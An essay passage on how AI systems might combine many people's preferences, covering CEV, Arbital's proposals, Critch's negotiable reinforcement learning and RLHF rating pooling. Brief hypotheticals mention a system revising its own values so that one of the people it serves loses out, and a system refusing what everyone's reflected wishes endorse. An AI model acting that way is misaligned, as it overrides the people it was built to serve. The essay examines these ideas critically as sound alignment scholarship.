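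If an AI system knew what everybody wanted and how strongly, its designers could have it add up all their preferences. They could also have it first exclude all preferences about other people, as Dworkin would, or exclude only the hostile ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours something like the last option in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he proposes giving no weight to wishes for other people's suffering.

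These methods can be compared on three decisions. The first is whether to let ten spectators humiliate a stranger, when each spectator would gain 1 and the stranger would lose 8. The second is whether a town of 100 people should force thirty of them to keep a weekly day of rest. The other seventy want everyone to keep it and sincerely think it would do the thirty good. If the thirty are forced, each of the seventy gains 1 and each of the thirty loses 2. The third is whether to release ten political prisoners. Each prisoner would gain 20 and 1,000 strangers would gain 0.5 each, but some officials would lose their jobs, a loss of 300 in total.

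| | Humiliation | Compulsory rest day | Releasing the prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everything | +2 | +10 | +400 |
| Drop all preferences about others | −8 | −60 | −100 |
| Drop only hostile preferences | −8 | +10 | +400 |

Excluding all preferences about other people protects the stranger and the thirty, but it keeps the prisoners in jail because it also excludes the strangers' wish that others have basic rights. It excludes most views about how society should be organised as well. A rule like Russell's, which excludes only hostile preferences, discounts what sadists want and frees the prisoners, but it doesn't protect the thirty from the majority, because the seventy bear them no ill will.

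The designers would also have to say which wishes are hostile. They might include a wish to punish criminals in order to deter crime, and a victim's wish for retribution, but exclude a bystander's wish that criminals suffer in the name of justice. The wish to rank above other people is no easier for a machine to classify than it was for Harsanyi. The best argument for some such exclusion may be that people would agree to it, as in Goodin's truce, because most of us care more about running our own lives than about controlling other people's.

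Averaging people's values raises a different problem, even when nobody is cruel. Suppose Ann cares only about keeping land wild and Bob cares only about building houses. If each value has a strength from 0 to 1, we can measure the conflict within an agent by multiplying the strengths of values that recommend opposite actions. Ann's conflict is 1 × 0 = 0, and so is Bob's. An agent with the average of their values holds both at 0.5, so its conflict is 0.25. Tossing one coin to decide whose attitude to wild land to copy, and another to decide whose attitude to houses, would be no better. A quarter of the agents made this way would hold both values at full strength, with a conflict of 1, and the rest would have none, so the average would also be 0.25. If people's values have settled over time into patterns they can live with, averaging seems to break up those patterns.

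But conflict within a set of values isn't obviously a fault. A shopper who wants a loaf that is both large and cheap has conflicting values, and it would be silly for her to stop caring about the price. An agent that wants only paperclips has no conflict. A system that serves both Ann and Bob ought to face hard choices about land, because they disagree about it. The objection is more worrying if the system can revise its own values to reduce conflict. The easiest revision would be to stop valuing either the wild land or the houses, which would leave one of the two people it was meant to serve with nothing.

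### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes that agree with one another, instead of on people's present wishes.

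One of Yudkowsky's examples is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants. His system would first determine which of Fred's desires Fred wants it to count, and only then work out what would satisfy them. A wish to be better can then exclude a stronger desire, as Goodin needed it to for the ashamed spectator, whose wish to reform might be weaker than his wish to watch.

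The method depends on what Fred already believes about hatred. If he thought hatred was an excellent reason to kill, he might still want Steve dead however long he reflected, as Gibbard's Caligula would. Yudkowsky warns people against treating their friends this way. We are bad at guessing what others would want after years of reflection, and we easily find excuses to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that.

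Even improved wishes will sometimes conflict. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and settled they are as well as how many people hold them, so a mild and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%. Adding up satisfaction can give the same result: if each of the 60% cares with a strength of 1, the 10% win once each of them cares more than six times as much. But Yudkowsky also favours caution, so blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the reasons are far beyond what people now understand. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the system shouldn't make us eat it, though it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

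He gives no formula, but suppose the system acts only when support is at least three times as strong as opposition. Ten spectators, with 10 units of support against the victim's 8, would not be enough to make it act, but 24 would. A bias towards caution protects the victim against larger crowds than simple addition does, without excluding any preferences. Like discounting the spectators' gains, it still fails if the crowd is large enough.

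Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the bias before he finished the essay. A rule that makes it hard to get anything done also makes it hard to replace the programmers' initial rules with better ones. He decided that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite those rules completely, and that humanity could adopt a more cautious arrangement afterwards. Under this revision, the victim's protection depends on what most people would want after reflection.

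A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further we extrapolate people's wishes, because people differ more in their ideals than in their everyday wishes. The commenter suggests combining people's wishes first and improving the result afterwards. That might produce more agreement, but Fred's hatred would be included in the total before reflection could remove it.

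Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website about AI alignment, says that a system should leave alone whatever people don't agree on. If nearly everyone would rather not be turned into paperclips but they disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the first and let them choose their own toppings. If two people want different juices and it can fetch only one, it should look for a juice they both like, and failing that, perhaps toss a coin. This advice is sensible for choices about food, but it helps less when leaving people alone means that the ten spectators humiliate the stranger themselves.

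### A selfish majority

Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice, even after reflection. The other 80% would protect themselves but might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. The victims would not be among the people whose wishes the system considered, so only people who cared about fairness would object. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but still refused to forbid it in advance.

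He would not write a list of rights into the system or tell it to favour compassion over hatred, and his reason is the same in both cases. Any such rule must come from somebody's mind. If most people would share it after reflection, the system will find it in their minds, and if they wouldn't, the programmers are imposing it on them. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead he would allow an off switch, perhaps controlled by one person who looks at the result and can only approve or reject it.

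A questioner in the essay replies that rights needn't give a minority power over everybody else, since they can leave people in charge of themselves. Yudkowsky answers that humanity could move from a collective decision to separate individual ones but not back again, because separate individuals would have no way to change the arrangement that separated them. He prefers to start with the collective decision because it can be reversed. But a majority could also do something irreversible, such as excluding the minority from all later decisions, a possibility Yudkowsky mentions. If the aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes, the case for protecting the minority's vote at the start seems as good as the case for keeping the majority's options open.

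Yudkowsky also says he would refuse to help people do some things even if everyone's improved wishes agreed on them, and he thinks the system should refuse too. This is close to Carlsmith's refusal to help make anyone suffer. It is hard to see how the programmers could ensure that the system refuses without writing in some of their own values.

Arbital comes closer to excluding preferences. It suggests the following procedure:

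1. Work out what everyone alive would want, and let the improved wishes of the people who contributed to the project accept or reject the result as a whole.
2. If they reject it, start again without any part of anyone's will that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. Let the contributors accept or reject the new result.
3. If they reject that too, shut the system down.

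The reason for the exclusion in step 2 is that someone who thinks it acceptable to overrule others whenever he can is in no position to complain when they overrule him. This reason doesn't depend on totals and would also apply to a vote or a negotiation. But the exclusion targets a general willingness to ignore others, so it might not exclude a spectator who, if he were in charge, would look after everybody conscientiously but allow himself one humiliation a year. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, although the scheme was supposed to stop the system's builders from having a special say.

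Negotiation between people's improved wishes would have its own problem with cruelty. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits the point to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 99% of people want the same heaven, worth 1 to each of them, and the other 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each person in it. Each side sends delegates to bargain, and if they fail to agree, one person picked at random becomes dictator. Without a deal, a member of the majority can expect

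0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would be better off giving the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to create hell. The 1% needn't be bluffing, since they really do want to create it.

Nobody has added up satisfaction in this example, and the cruel side is tiny. It still wins because the procedure counts its wish when working out what would happen without a deal. If we left out that wish and assumed a cruel dictator would simply give the majority nothing, the majority could expect 0.99 without a deal and would have no reason to give in. Yudkowsky concludes instead that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. Either change removes the threat, but someone who keeps the random dictator needs to exclude the cruel preference even though she is only running a negotiation.

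### Whose wishes to include

Any of these procedures needs a list of the people whose preferences count. Arbital proposes everyone now alive. It would leave out other mammals, partly because their improved wishes might be bizarre, and partly because if we ought to care about animals, our own improved wishes should include concern for them. A small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevail, since few other people would gain much from that cruelty.

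As Arbital acknowledges, the same two arguments would justify consulting only the people who built the system. Other people's improved wishes might also contain horrors, and if the builders ought to care about other people, the builders' own improved wishes would include that concern. Arbital's remaining reason is that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can fight over the project or withdraw their support. This makes inclusion depend on the ability to cause trouble, and Rawls objected to settling justice by threat advantage for the same reason. Arbital also applies its reason inconsistently. It includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, mainly because ignoring them would be a rotten thing to do. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement that might extend to animals.

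A commenter on the Arbital page raises the opposite difficulty. Giving everyone alive equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of particular researchers, investors and regulators, the people who can most easily refuse to cooperate. If the purpose of including people is to prevent a fight, perhaps each should get enough influence to keep them from starting one. The commenter doubts that growing wealth would make the question unimportant. Even if everyone could live comfortably, many people care about what happens in the rest of the world, and satisfying one person's wishes about that uses resources that someone else wants for something different.

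### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about how likely things are. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what happens when two people share a machine but disagree about these probabilities. He wanted the machine to follow a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better by one person's own expectations without being worse by the other's.

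In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks and isn't persuaded.

If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if the camera shows red and Bob gets it if the camera shows green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his, so both prefer it to the split.

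A robot that looks at the picture and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will never carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake whatever the colour if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, always gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, and always gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3. Tossing a coin when two options tie doesn't help, because either Alice or Bob can then expect a utility of no more than 20.

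To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the picture is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| After a red picture | Score with equal weights | Score with shifted weights |
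|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The robot now gives Alice the cake, and by the same reasoning it would have given Bob the cake if the picture had been green. If Alice and Bob had been only 60% sure, the bet would have been worth just 18 to each of them. The weights after a red picture would then have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still have split the cake. Under this rule, the robot makes the bet only when both Alice and Bob want it.

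Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy has to shift weight towards the preferences of whoever better predicts what the machine observes. When people have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the weights stay fixed and the policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

This result is awkward for anyone whose reason for adding up satisfaction is that she wants people to have more of it. Whichever colour appears, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30, and splitting the cake gives them 40. They can each expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the camera. A third party who cared about the outcome would split the cake, overruling both of them. Critics of Pareto principles for lotteries have this kind of case in mind.

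The shifts can also become extreme. If the robot takes three pictures, and Alice and Bob are as confident about each as they were about the first, three reds leave her weight 729 times his. Bob's preferences then count for almost nothing in the robot's next decisions. He accepted those terms, but it seems harsh for his wishes about dinner to lose their weight because he made wrong predictions about a camera. Accurate predictions also don't show that a person's preferences are decent. If Alice wanted Bob to go hungry, predicting well would give that wish more weight too.

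Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough. A policy that ignores Bob from the start is also Pareto optimal, and no one would expect him to agree to it. A full agreement would also have to give each person at least what they could get without the shared machine, and discourage them from lying about their beliefs and preferences.

### What pooled ratings add up

Chatbot developers mostly rely on people's ratings rather than writing down anyone's utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two replies. A second program learns to predict their choices and scores replies accordingly, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers designed the method for a single person's judgements but almost always pool the ratings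 of many people.

They cite a result, also from 2024, that this pooling is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Suppose 100 raters compare three jokes, one cruel, one mild and one dull. Sixty rank them cruel, mild, dull, and the other forty rank them mild, dull, cruel.

- The cruel joke gets 60 × 2 = 120 points.
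- The mild joke gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140.
- The dull joke gets 40 × 1 = 40.

The mild joke wins, although most raters prefer the cruel one. If the developers hadn't included the dull joke, the cruel one would have won by 60 to 40, even with every rater's opinion of the other two jokes unchanged. So the winner depends partly on which replies the developers compare, much as normalised totals depended on which holidays were available.

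If everyone always picks the option they rank higher, the strength of their preferences makes no difference. The cruel joke would get 120 points whether the forty found it slightly tasteless or deeply wounding. In the usual mathematical model of raters, strength matters a little more, because people choose less consistently when they don't much care. In the simplest version, a rater whose utility for one reply is higher by d picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is about 55% if d is 0.2 and over 99% if d is 5. If the sixty raters barely preferred the cruel joke (d = 0.2) and the forty strongly preferred the mild one (d = 5), the mild joke would win about two thirds of the comparisons between them. But a rater who already picks the same reply every time gains no influence by caring more. Pooled ratings therefore let a minority with strong preferences defeat a majority that hardly cares,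 but strong preferences help the minority much less when the majority chooses consistently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what raters are asked to judge. Developers often ask which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one the rater would enjoy. A rater with cruel preferences, such as one who likes seeing people humiliated, can still honestly report that a reply is harmful, and his enjoyment then doesn't count toward the total. The question works as one of Goodin's input filters, without anyone having to examine the rater's motives.

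Pooling raters' answers doesn't filter out ignorance or prejudice about what is harmful. If most raters don't notice that a picture demeans women or that a phrase is antisemitic, a system trained on their pooled answers learns not to flag it either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. They mention going further and following whoever objects most strongly. Like comparing claims one at a time by their strength, that would protect the victim from the ten spectators but not from a single fanatic who cared more than the victim does.

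### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. They doubt that people will ever agree on how to compare one person's gains with another's. Even if people did agree, a single system that tried to optimise everything for everyone would have to gather and use far too much information, which is the problem that defeated central planners. Developers also answer to investors and governments, so they are unlikely to build a perfectly impartial system. A system that claimed to be impartial might serve its creators while holding enormous power.

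They propose that each system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good personal assistant should learn what its user cares about, leave hard personal choices to her, and respect other people. If she is angry and wants to hurt someone, it might try to talk her out of it, and it might refuse if she asks it to do the harm itself. Some existing methods partly do this by training systems to follow written principles, sometimes drawn up with the public's help.

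Such standards mainly limit what the system will do, so they resemble Goodin's output filters. An assistant can help a man write a truthful complaint about his neighbour's illegal extension without asking whether he is acting out of spite. It can also refuse to help him poison the neighbour's dog, even if he thinks his reasons are good. This avoids much of the difficulty of telling malice from grievance.

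People may not agree on the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several answers to this problem. Designers can use the standards that people would agree to, without holding a negotiation each time. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can run separate systems. Where a system could do serious harm, everyone has some reason to accept at least minimal safety rules. They also argue that people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

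This last claim is plausible, since people who disagree about religion still drive on the same side of the road. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because what people would agree to depends on what each could get without a deal, and the companies that build these systems can get a lot without one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest either starting from a fair bargaining position or requiring standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Under either approach, the designers would still have to decide which objections are fair, including whether a spectator's disappointment is one of them.

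Writing a standard may also involve adding up gains and losses, particularly when the system can't tell its users apart. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant how to open a common lock. Of these, 990 want to open their own front door, and an answer is worth 1 to each of them. The other ten are burglars, each of whom would gain 40 and cause their victims a loss of 110. If everyone's satisfaction counts, the total from answering is 990 + 400 − 1,100 = +290, so the assistant should answer. If the burglars' gains are excluded, the total is −110, so it should refuse.

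Russell's rule wouldn't exclude those gains, because the burglars want the silver, not anyone's suffering. Rawls would exclude them because they depend on injustice. A designer who never adds up gains and losses could reach the same refusal by asking which rule the victims could reasonably reject. She would compare a victim's loss of 110 with a locked-out resident's loss of 1, and would consider the burglars' gains only if she thought a burglar's disappointment was an objection worth considering.
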